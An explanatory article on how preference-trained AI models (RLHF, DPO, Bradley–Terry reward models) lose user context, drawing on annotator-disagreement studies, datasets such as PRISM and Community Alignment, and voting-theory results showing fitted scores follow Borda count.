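# Why preference-trained AI models miss context, and how to test and correct it

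## How preference-based alignment works and what counts as context

Preference-based alignment trains an AI system to behave as people's choices between its outputs indicate it should. Developers use it mainly on AI assistants, which are chat programs that run on a language model. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Prediction alone makes a poor assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Developers therefore need a way to select what the model should write from everything it could plausibly write. Asking people which of two answers is better is often easier than asking experts to write excellent answers.

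Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the aim as aligning language models with the user's intent. But people with quite different intentions type the same words, and the standard method stores those words and the choice between responses, with very little about the person or the reason.

### From choices to a trained assistant

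Rafailov and colleagues describe a three-phase pipeline from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI project. The pipeline usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the language model further on high-quality examples of the task, such as good dialogue.

Next, developers collect judgements. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and an annotator (a person who judges answers to produce training or test data) picks the better one. This gives a comparison, a record of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, note that some projects ask for a ranking of several answers, or for scores from 1 to 5, and that developers then often reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected",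 which discards how much better the preferred answer was. Some developers replace the annotator with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare answers according to written instructions.

Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second network, often a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. To get from choices to numbers, they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

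$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left-hand side is the chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The function $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. A lead of 1 point corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points to about 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average of

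$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons. A reward model that puts the chosen answer 3 points ahead incurs a loss of about 0.05 on that record, while one that puts it 3 points behind incurs about 3.05, so the pressure is strongest where the model is confidently wrong. Only the gap matters. Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt leaves all the predicted choices as they were.

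In the last phase the assistant trains on the score. It writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of the kinds of answer that scored well. The whole procedure takes its common name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from this phase. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

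where $\pi$ is the assistant in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this phase, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assistant's answers have drifted from the earlier model's. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty the assistant could wander into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores mean little, or settle on a few high-scoring answers and repeat them.

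Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption but replaces the score with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which comes from the assistant's own probabilities. Developers can then fit the assistant to the comparisons without a separate reward model, which makes training simpler and less computationally demanding. However, the method uses the same comparisons, so it does not supply any information they lack.

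### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose the prompt "Is coffee good for you?" gets two answers: A lists coffee's general benefits, and B warns about blood pressure. Both may be accurate and well written. In this invented example, A is better for 70% of the people who ask, and B is better for the other 30%, who have hypertension (persistently high blood pressure). The better answer depends on whether the person asking has hypertension, which neither the prompt nor the answers reveal.

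An annotator comparing this pair has to imagine who is asking. If annotators choose the answer that would suit them best, and they resemble the askers, about 70% of them will choose A, and a score gap of roughly 0.85 in A's favour reproduces that split. If each annotator pictures the typical asker instead, they may all choose A, and the data won't reflect the people with hypertension at all. In both cases A gets the higher score, and training pushes the assistant towards A for everyone.

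Hypertension is here a piece of context, meaning any fact about the user, purpose, situation, conversation or criteria that can change which answer is better. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the idea a formal shape. A user begins with an intent $i$ and picks a prompt $x$ that expresses part of it. An answer has a utility $u(i,y)$ that depends on the intent, and the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices for any one intent:

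$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid i) = \sigma\big(u(i,y_1) - u(i,y_2)\big)$$

The annotator sees only the prompt, so they must infer what the user probably meant, and they will often find several possible intents. The ordinary reward model uses the prompt $x$ where this formula uses the intent $i$. This substitution makes little difference when the prompt makes the intent clear. But "Is coffee good for you?" is an underspecified prompt, meaning it omits information needed to tell which answer is better.

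Facts about the user are the most familiar kind of context. Pitis and colleagues mention that the best reply may depend on the asker's education if the question is technical, and on whether the asker is a doctor if it is medical. The user's purpose is another kind of context, and it can override facts about the user. A student with hypertension who needs a paragraph on the benefits of coffee for a school assignment wants something close to answer A.

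The situation includes the time and place of the exchange and the product the assistant is part of. Pitis and colleagues give the example of etiquette, where good advice varies with the user's location. For the coffee question, an assistant on a heart clinic's website has more reason to give answer B than the same assistant on a coffee roaster's. The earlier conversation can contain any of these facts. For example, the user may have mentioned blood pressure tablets ten messages ago, but the comparison may not include those messages. The kinds of context therefore overlap, but they are worth separating because a developer usually knows the product's setting, while only the user knows what the answer is for.

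The criteria that the judge was told to use are easier to forget, because users never see them. Annotators told to reward a direct answer to the question may choose A, but if told to penalise any omitted health risk, they will probably choose B for the same asker. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks, annotators had to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation of a story, but also had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. Someone who read the resulting comparisons without the instructions would see happy passages lose to gloomier ones for no apparent reason. Even the instructions did not define the task completely, since the annotators had also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled.

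Written criteria can also differ from the ones people apply. In the same project, annotators chose the best of several summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Their instructions penalised information that did not appear in the source but did not mention copying. Models trained on 60,000 of these judgements learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred the results to human-written reference summaries in 96% and 84% of cases respectively, but the researchers disagreed with those preferences. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the OpenAI team's own account of the work, suggests that annotators who wanted to work fast could select whichever summary copied. That explanation is a guess about motive, but the mismatch between the written criteria and the annotators' choices is clear, and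 no field in the comparisons would have revealed it.

Underspecified judgements have been a problem since this pipeline was first used on language models. In a lesson headed "Ambiguous tasks make labeling hard", Ziegler and colleagues wrote that when each candidate summary has some fault, an annotator must weigh one kind of fault against another, and that honest annotators, themselves included, struggle to do so consistently. They doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would remove the difficulty, and suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction. Pitis and colleagues later cited this passage in support of specifying the context first. That stretches it somewhat, because Ziegler and colleagues wanted fuller feedback about the answer and did not propose recording anything about the user.

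### Basic and non-basic judgements

Pitis and colleagues use a distinction from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen to explain why so many comparisons behave like the coffee pair. In the wording they quote, a value judgement is "basic" if it is supposed to apply under all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Sen's earlier version, in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), defines the term relative to a particular person. A judgement is basic to someone if "no conceivable revision of factual assumptions" would lead that person to revise it. Putnam reproduces this version in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004).

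Sen gives the example of someone who judges that a rise in national income indicates a better economic situation. The judgement is non-basic for that person if they would take it back in a case where the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. The same test works on an annotator's comparison of two answers. If an annotator who chose answer A would not choose it for an asker with hypertension, the choice rested on an unstated assumption about who was asking.

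Sen noticed that a single reversal is enough to prove a judgement non-basic, but that no test can prove a judgement basic. Nobody has considered every conceivable circumstance, and a person whose view survives ten changes of fact may abandon it at the eleventh. Anyone who collects comparisons can therefore show that a particular choice depends on context, but cannot certify that it doesn't. This means a developer cannot safely set aside a list of "context-free" prompts at the start and check only the rest for missing context.

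It is an open question how many comparisons are non-basic. Pitis and colleagues write "many, perhaps most", but support this with examples rather than a count. The distinction also fits some kinds of context better than others. Learning that the asker has hypertension is a revision of fact in exactly Sen's sense. Being told to reward brevity instead of thoroughness looks more like a change of standard, unless one treats "these are the criteria for this task" as another fact about the circumstances. That extension seems harmless in practice, since either change can reverse the choice and the comparison omits both.

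Standard practice assumes that none of this matters much. Lambert and colleagues list, among the unstated presumptions of RLHF, that shifts in people's preferences over time and between contexts do not undermine the reward model as a target for training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as dependent on context and framing, and as having many dimensions that the method reduces to one number. The presumption is reasonable where context rarely reverses the choice, because a score for the average case will then serve nearly everyone, and the method has produced assistants that converse and write code well. The method does harm on requests like the coffee question, where a sizeable minority needs the other answer.

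### Three failures

When an assistant gives answer A to a person with hypertension, the cause may lie at different points in the pipeline, and the repair depends on where it lies.

The context may never have been recorded. In the case discussed so far, the annotator had some asker in mind, but the comparison kept only the prompt, the answers and the choice. Context that influenced a judgement but does not reach the reward model is called hidden context. More training on the same records cannot recover which asker each annotator had in mind, so the remedies have to start with what people are asked and what gets recorded.

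The context may also be present but have no effect. Suppose the user writes, "I have high blood pressure. Is coffee good for you?", and the reward model still scores A higher, perhaps because most of its training comparisons favored upbeat, general answers. Pitis and colleagues found that existing models benefit from added context but sometimes fail to take full account of it. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a reward model's error in comparing two answers is at most the sum of two parts, one from getting the context wrong and one from misjudging the answers given the right context. Better records can reduce only the first part, so the effort of collecting context is wasted if the second is large.

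Finally, the assistant may use context where it does not apply. For example, it may have stored the user's hypertension from an earlier conversation. When the user asks on behalf of a healthy friend whether coffee is good for you, or wants help with the school paragraph, the assistant warns about blood pressure. The stored fact is true but irrelevant to these requests. A developer can easily cause this failure while trying to stop the assistant from ignoring context, because a reward model that has learned to favour any answer mentioning the user's condition will do well on every test in which the condition matters. To catch the error, the test set also needs requests from the same user for which answer A is still right.

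## Collecting comparisons: what annotators are not told

Context is usually lost before anyone trains a reward model. Research groups and companies often take prompts from logs of real conversations and pay strangers to judge the answers. For each comparison, these annotators have to guess what the user wanted, and nobody records the guess.

It is hard to measure how well annotators guess a user's preferences, because the user is rarely available to ask. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a related task in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* They asked writers to label the emotions in their own texts, then compared those labels with outsiders' labels. The outsiders, both people and language models, often failed to match the writers' labels. Human outsiders did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. Labelling emotions differs from choosing between answers, but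 both tasks require the annotator to infer from a short text something that only its author knows.

### How often annotators split, and over what

If several annotators guess independently about the same pair, their guesses can differ and produce a split vote. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released only with combined votes. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers and four annotators per pair, who chose an answer or declared a tie and marked their preference as significant or slight. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators per pair scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. *Diverging Preferences* treats a difference of 1 between these scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

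Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, there were significant preferences on both sides. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The standard release of HelpSteer2 shows less disagreement than this because its makers removed the pairs on which annotators differed most.

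To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. One pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
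| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety concerns justify holding back | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One answer helps and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
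| Refuse or refuse | Two different ways of declining | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some annotators missed or forgave | 14% | 24% |

Only the top row is labeled as missing context, but missing context probably contributes to several other rows. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Someone at the shop counter wants the short answer, while someone planning an anniversary may want the long one. How complex an answer should be depends on what the user already knows. Aesthetic taste differs because two people with the same information can like different poems, but the record still reflects the annotator's taste rather than that of the person who asked for the poem.

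The percentages are based on the researchers' own interpretations of each disagreement, and the three readers agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Length and format probably do belong near the top of the ranking, but a difference of a few percentage points between two rows means little.

### What happens to a split vote

When a pair of responses receives five votes, developers usually keep the majority's choice and discard the other labels, as *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes. A 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote then become the same record, "A preferred to B". The Bradley–Terry model would represent a 60% preference for A as a score gap of about 0.4, but a reward model trained only on the majority record can always lower its loss on that record by widening the gap. Storing all five votes as separate comparisons preserves the 3–2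 split, but not the reason for it.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models separate the two situations. They trained several from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and measured score gaps on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, had an average gap of 1.57 on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice and 1.22 on pairs where annotators diverged. On the stark splits, where a small gap would be most desirable, the average was 1.34. It was substantially lower, at 0.86, only on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. The model had learned something about indifference, but it treated strong disagreement almost like consensus.

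On MultiPref, training on every vote made a Bradley–Terry model less confident in general, cutting its average predicted win probability on agreed pairs from 0.79 to 0.67, but a small gap between two responses' scores still did not reveal which pairs were divisive. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing would score 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 whichever way the votes were stored, while the researchers' own models, which output a spread of scores, reached 0.58 to 0.65.

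Replacing people with an LLM judge does not avoid the problem. Given the judging prompt from Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models, a judge named a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where people had disagreed and 73% of those where they had agreed. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often where people had disagreed (57%) than where they had agreed (65%), but where they had disagreed sharply, the rate was again 65%.

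LLM judges also gave lower scores to answers that asked for the missing context. On a set of underspecified prompts, these answers averaged 6.94 out of 10, while answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores answers to real users' requests. In six underspecified cases, one of the models had asked for clarification, and that model lost in five of them. Six cases prove little alone, but they are consistent with the scores. The benefit of a clarifying question comes in the next message, which isn't included when a judge scores single replies. Developers who train models to ask questions may therefore see their benchmark results fall even as the models serve users better.

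### Giving judges the context

If judges sometimes split because facts are missing, supplying those facts should make them agree more often. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations*, on prompts that researchers use to rank models. Their opening example is the question "Is coffee good for you?" They took 3,580 requests from five benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify them. It labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous, with some requests in more than one class. An open-ended request can be clear, so the 76% overstates the problem. They also applied a stricter filter, asking three language models whether each request needed more context to be answered well. All three flagged 1,881 requests, slightly more than half.

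For each request, the same models then wrote up to ten follow-up questions with possible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". One consistent set of these answers served as the context for an imagined user. People who checked a sample judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. Judges compared responses from three pairs of models under three conditions: neither the judges nor the models had the context, only the judges had it, or both had it. For every pair and condition, three people rated the responses to each of 100 requests, for a total of 2,700 ratings. LLM judges covered all 1,881 requests.

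Agreement, measured as the average share of judges who sided with the majority, was 66–71% among people without context, 71–75% when they saw it, and 74–76% when the models saw it too. Only one of the six increases was statistically significant. Agreement among LLM judges rose by 3 to 11 points, and every increase was significant. Three people choosing at random would score between 65% and 75%, depending on how often they called a tie, so the human judges agreed about as much as chance would produce without context and slightly more with it. Agreement may have been low partly because Malaviya and colleagues deliberately paired models of similar rank, whose answers would be hard to choose between anyway.

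They also reported that context can change which model wins. The table gives the first model's lead (its win rate minus its rival's) in percentage points.

| Models | Judges | No context | Judges only | Judges and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over Gemini-1.5-Flash | People | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| | LLMs | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet over Llama-3.1-405B | People | +21 | +9 | +31 |
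| | LLMs | 0 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma-2-27B over Jamba-1.5-Large | People | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| | LLMs | +16 | −6 | +28 |

The "judges only" column matters most for collecting comparisons, because the models wrote those answers without context, as in the previous column. LLM judges reversed two of the rankings and turned a tie into a loss, but the human ranking did not change for any pair. Human verdicts reversed only when the models had also seen the context and written new answers, which mainly shows that some models used the context better than others. Each human figure is based on at most 100 requests, so leads below about 20 points could be sampling error. The reversal is therefore well supported for LLM judges, but not for people judging the same answers.

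When judges were given context, the share of their written justifications that relied on surface features such as tone, length and formatting also fell, by 5 to 7 percentage points. This fits with length and format being prominent causes of disagreement, since annotators who don't know what the user needs can still see which answer is tidier.

Malaviya and colleagues next tested which users GPT-4o's default answers suit, meaning the answers it gives when a request doesn't describe the user. Gemini-1.5-Pro, a Google model, rated how relevant these answers would be to different kinds of people. The ratings were higher for Western cultural settings, middle-to-high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. The researchers suggest that the answers favour WEIRD users (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), but say this needs stronger evidence. The income result is the least certain,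 because human ratings on 75 requests correlated with the model's at only 0.28 for income, compared with 0.53 for culture and 0.65 for age.

Every model in that study dates from 2024 or earlier, so its rankings are out of date. A newer test, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), gave LLM judges information explaining a user's request before they ruled on safety. This consistently improved their accuracy on one dataset but had no significant effect on another, and irrelevant information made little difference to most judges. Context has therefore helped LLM judges again, but not on every dataset. The newer test does not establish whether context still increases agreement among human annotators when they compare current models' answers.

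### Letting the asker judge

Developers can also avoid inventing a user by having the person who writes the prompt judge the answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each participant completed a survey about their background, values and wishes for AI behaviour, then held conversations on topics they chose. Up to four of the study's 21 language models replied to each opening message. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without being told what a good answer looks like. The dataset links every rating to the participant's profile.

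Individual differences in ratings persisted even among people who had asked essentially the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants whose prompts amounted to "Does God exist?" No model was the first choice of a majority, either. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25% for a random pick.

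PRISM gets closer to a real user's judgment than a hired stranger can, but it still falls short. Its participants were paid to chat, and the researchers steered many conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects, so few people had a practical task that the answer could help or hinder. Each participant's profile describes the person without recording what they needed the answer for. Because participants wrote their own prompts, few answers were rated by more than one person, so when two participants' ratings differ, the cause may be the people or their questions.

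*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addresses this last weakness with Community Alignment, a dataset built at Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The annotators opened some conversations with prompts from the researchers and others with their own, and wrote every later message themselves. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how opinion on a single set of answers is distributed. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, against 6 in PRISM, which gives more evidence about each person's habits. But most of the people who judge a shared prompt did not write it, so they again have to imagine its purpose. A dataset therefore needs both shared prompts, which show how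 people differ over the same answers, and prompts that annotators write themselves, whose purpose they know.

### The answers on offer and the way they appear

Even people who compare answers to their own questions can choose only from the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues imagine someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want comfort that affirms their faith, and others want a secular reply. If every candidate answer is secular, users' choices can't reveal that some wanted a religious one, even if the developer carefully records who was asking.

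To see how often this happens, the team surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using answers it had curated to express different values. One scale ran from traditional to secular-rational values, and another from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both scales. The English answers of 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, where they matched 41% of people's preference scores. Among sets of four answers drawn at random from a model, only 15% included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Instructing the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60% and 53%.

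The choice of candidates then limited what training could achieve. The researchers used PRISM's prompts to try to steer two Llama models towards each of the four values. With ordinary candidates, including PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their untrained versions barely more often than chance. With the deliberately varied candidates, they won about 70–90% of the time. An LLM judge both chose the "preferred" answers and scored the outcome, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates but does not show how clearly real annotators would signal these values. The results do mean that PRISM's detailed profiles cannot make up for answers that were too alike.

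The order of the answers may also matter, though the evidence comes from older psychology research. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Malaviya and colleagues randomised the order of the two answers in their study. This prevents a bias toward one side from favouring either model, but any such bias still causes errors in individual records.

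In Wu's own experiment, fifty annotators picked the better of two AI answers. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the rival answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. The page showed no labels and no second answer to compare, so missing the swap doesn't prove that annotators had no preference. Written reasons accompany 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons and are a promising way to recover hidden context. The experiment suggests treating them with caution, though, because people can write a fluent reason for a choice they never made.

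The question also affects which option annotators choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short stretches of play in a driving game. A person could prefer the stretch that collected more points or the one in which the driver made better decisions, and these two rules can conflict. Although the game's goal stayed the same, training people in either rule brought their choices closely into line with it, and changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings. Annotators who rate the "helpfulness" of chat answers face a similar ambiguity, so the exact question should be recorded along with the choice.

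### Is the disagreement mostly noise?

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still attribute them to annotators who get tired, misread or click carelessly. On that view, the solution is to collect more votes, and focusing on context is a distraction.

Some of the disagreement between annotators is certainly noise. Errors account for 14% and 24% of the disagreements in the table of causes, and people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They favoured the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample was small, and a second verdict of "about the same" counted as a change. Still, some of the disagreement between two annotators would also appear if one annotator judged the same pairs twice, a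 few days apart.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM's data in which one participant had rated nearly identical exchanges twice. In 136 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers then examined the 44 inconsistent cases with identical text, and judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 of them. In another 14, they thought the participant had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.

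Cases of that second kind give the sceptic little support, because an annotator who pictures one sort of asker today and another tomorrow will contradict themselves when the prompt leaves the purpose open. Carelessness alone also does not explain well why LLM judges agreed more once they had context, although the evidence that context raises agreement among people is weaker.

Collecting more votes would not always correct for inconsistent annotators either, because they can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not know whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. But their result is also a reason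 not to assume that every minority vote reflects the needs of a distinct group, since some of those voters would have answered differently if asked again.

How much annotator disagreement to keep therefore depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll recommend resolving disagreement when there is a fact to find, such as how often a name occurs in a document, and preserving it when annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience. They warn against forcing agreement with ever stricter rules. In one project they describe, researchers who wanted consistent labels for television violence ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Comparisons of chat answers involve both kinds of judgement, often within one pair. A majority can reasonably settle whether an answer contains an arithmetic error, but not whether it is too long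 when annotators haven't been told who the reader is.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of items to find unstable votes cheaply. This would catch the annotator who gave three different opinions of the same greeting, but not annotators who consistently interpret "helpful" differently from one another, such as one who takes it to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

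## Fitting one score to judgements made in different contexts

Annotators who picture different askers or interpret "helpful" differently contribute to the same dataset, and the reward model fitted to it must give each answer one score. When a prompt has only two answers, the gap between their scores reflects how the annotators voted. With three or more answers, it is much harder to tell what the scores measure, and voting theory provides the explanation.

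### What the fitted score measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, added one variable to the usual description of preference learning. For a given prompt, an answer $a$ has a utility $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. The variable $z$ can stand for the identity of the annotator, the instructions they followed or even the day of the week. In any one context, people choose the answer with the higher utility, and choose at random if the two are equal. The comparisons therefore reveal only an average over contexts:

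$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\big[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big]$$

This is the chance that someone in a randomly drawn context prefers $a$ to $b$. In this model, preferences can split 70–30 even when each person is completely certain and makes no error.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks the answers by their Borda count, an answer's average chance of beating the others. In the related voting rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below them. A candidate whom nearly everyone ranks second can therefore beat one whom a majority ranks first.

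To see why the fit has this effect, consider the point at which training stops because no small change to any score would lower the loss. At that point, every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for $a$ if it is compared once with every other answer, and the right side is the number it wins on average in the data. Now add half a win to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself, so that every answer is compared with the same set of answers. A higher score then always means more predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation back to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

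The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

### The coffee question with two answers and with four

We can assign utilities to the two answers to "Is coffee good for you?" For the 70% of askers without hypertension, answer A (the general benefits) is worth 1 and answer B (the blood pressure warning) is worth 0. For the 30% with hypertension, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10, because the warning could spare them harm. The expected utility, averaged over everyone who asks, is 0.7 for A and 3 for B. But 70% of people choose A, so the fitted score still puts A ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, as before. The gap would be the same even if B were worth 1,000 to the people with hypertension.

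Two more answers, C and D, give the same warning as B but less clearly, and D is the less clear of the two. People without hypertension rank the answers A, B, C, D. People with hypertension prefer any warning to none, so they rank them B, C, D, A. The table gives each answer's chance of beating each of the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
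| A | – | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.3 | – | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | – | 1 | 1.3 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.3 |

B now has the higher sum, so the fitted score puts B ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. Solving the equations gives B a lead of about 0.27. The fitted model predicts that 57% of people prefer B to A, but 70% prefer A.

The order flips because the two groups place the answers different distances apart. People without hypertension rank A one place above B. People with hypertension rank B three places above A, because C and D fall in between. B therefore scores higher overall, since three places times 30% of the population is more than one place times 70%. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain more generally that Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's own ranking, then averages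 the percentiles. The gap between two answers' scores therefore depends on how many other answers people rank between them, not on how much more one answer benefits people than the other.

In this example the extra answers happened to move the score towards the option with the higher expected utility, but they can also move it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where the first answer is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, the second is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The first answer has the highest expected utility (6, against 2.8 and 2), and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The fitted score still ranks the second answer highest, because that answer beats the third 90% of the time and so has the highest Borda count.

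### What else moves the ranking

No set of scores could have reproduced the table exactly. A wins 70% of the time against both B and C, which requires A's score to be 0.85 above each of theirs, so B and C would have to score the same. Yet everyone prefers B to C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no scores are consistent with the choices, the fit finds the closest set of choice probabilities that some scores could produce, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. So if nearly all the coffee comparisons had been between A and B, A would have stayed ahead.

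The ranking also depends on which votes the developer keeps. Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins all three of its contests, so it comes first. If the developer keeps every vote, the same judgements put B first.

The ranking also depends on which answers are compared. Language models often produce many versions of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues note that a few near-copies can shift the scores of all the other answers. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. If A carries half the weight in the coffee example and the three warnings share the other half, A's average chance of winning is 0.60 and B's is 0.57, so A leads again. The correction makes the ranking more stable,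 but here it puts A first even though A has the lower expected utility. It also requires the developer to decide when two answers count as similar.

Annotators can also change the ranking on purpose. Researchers have long known that Borda count can reward voters for misreporting their preferences. In the coffee example, people who prefer A could put it back on top by pretending to rank B below C and D. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have the same incentive when they know their choices will shape a model.

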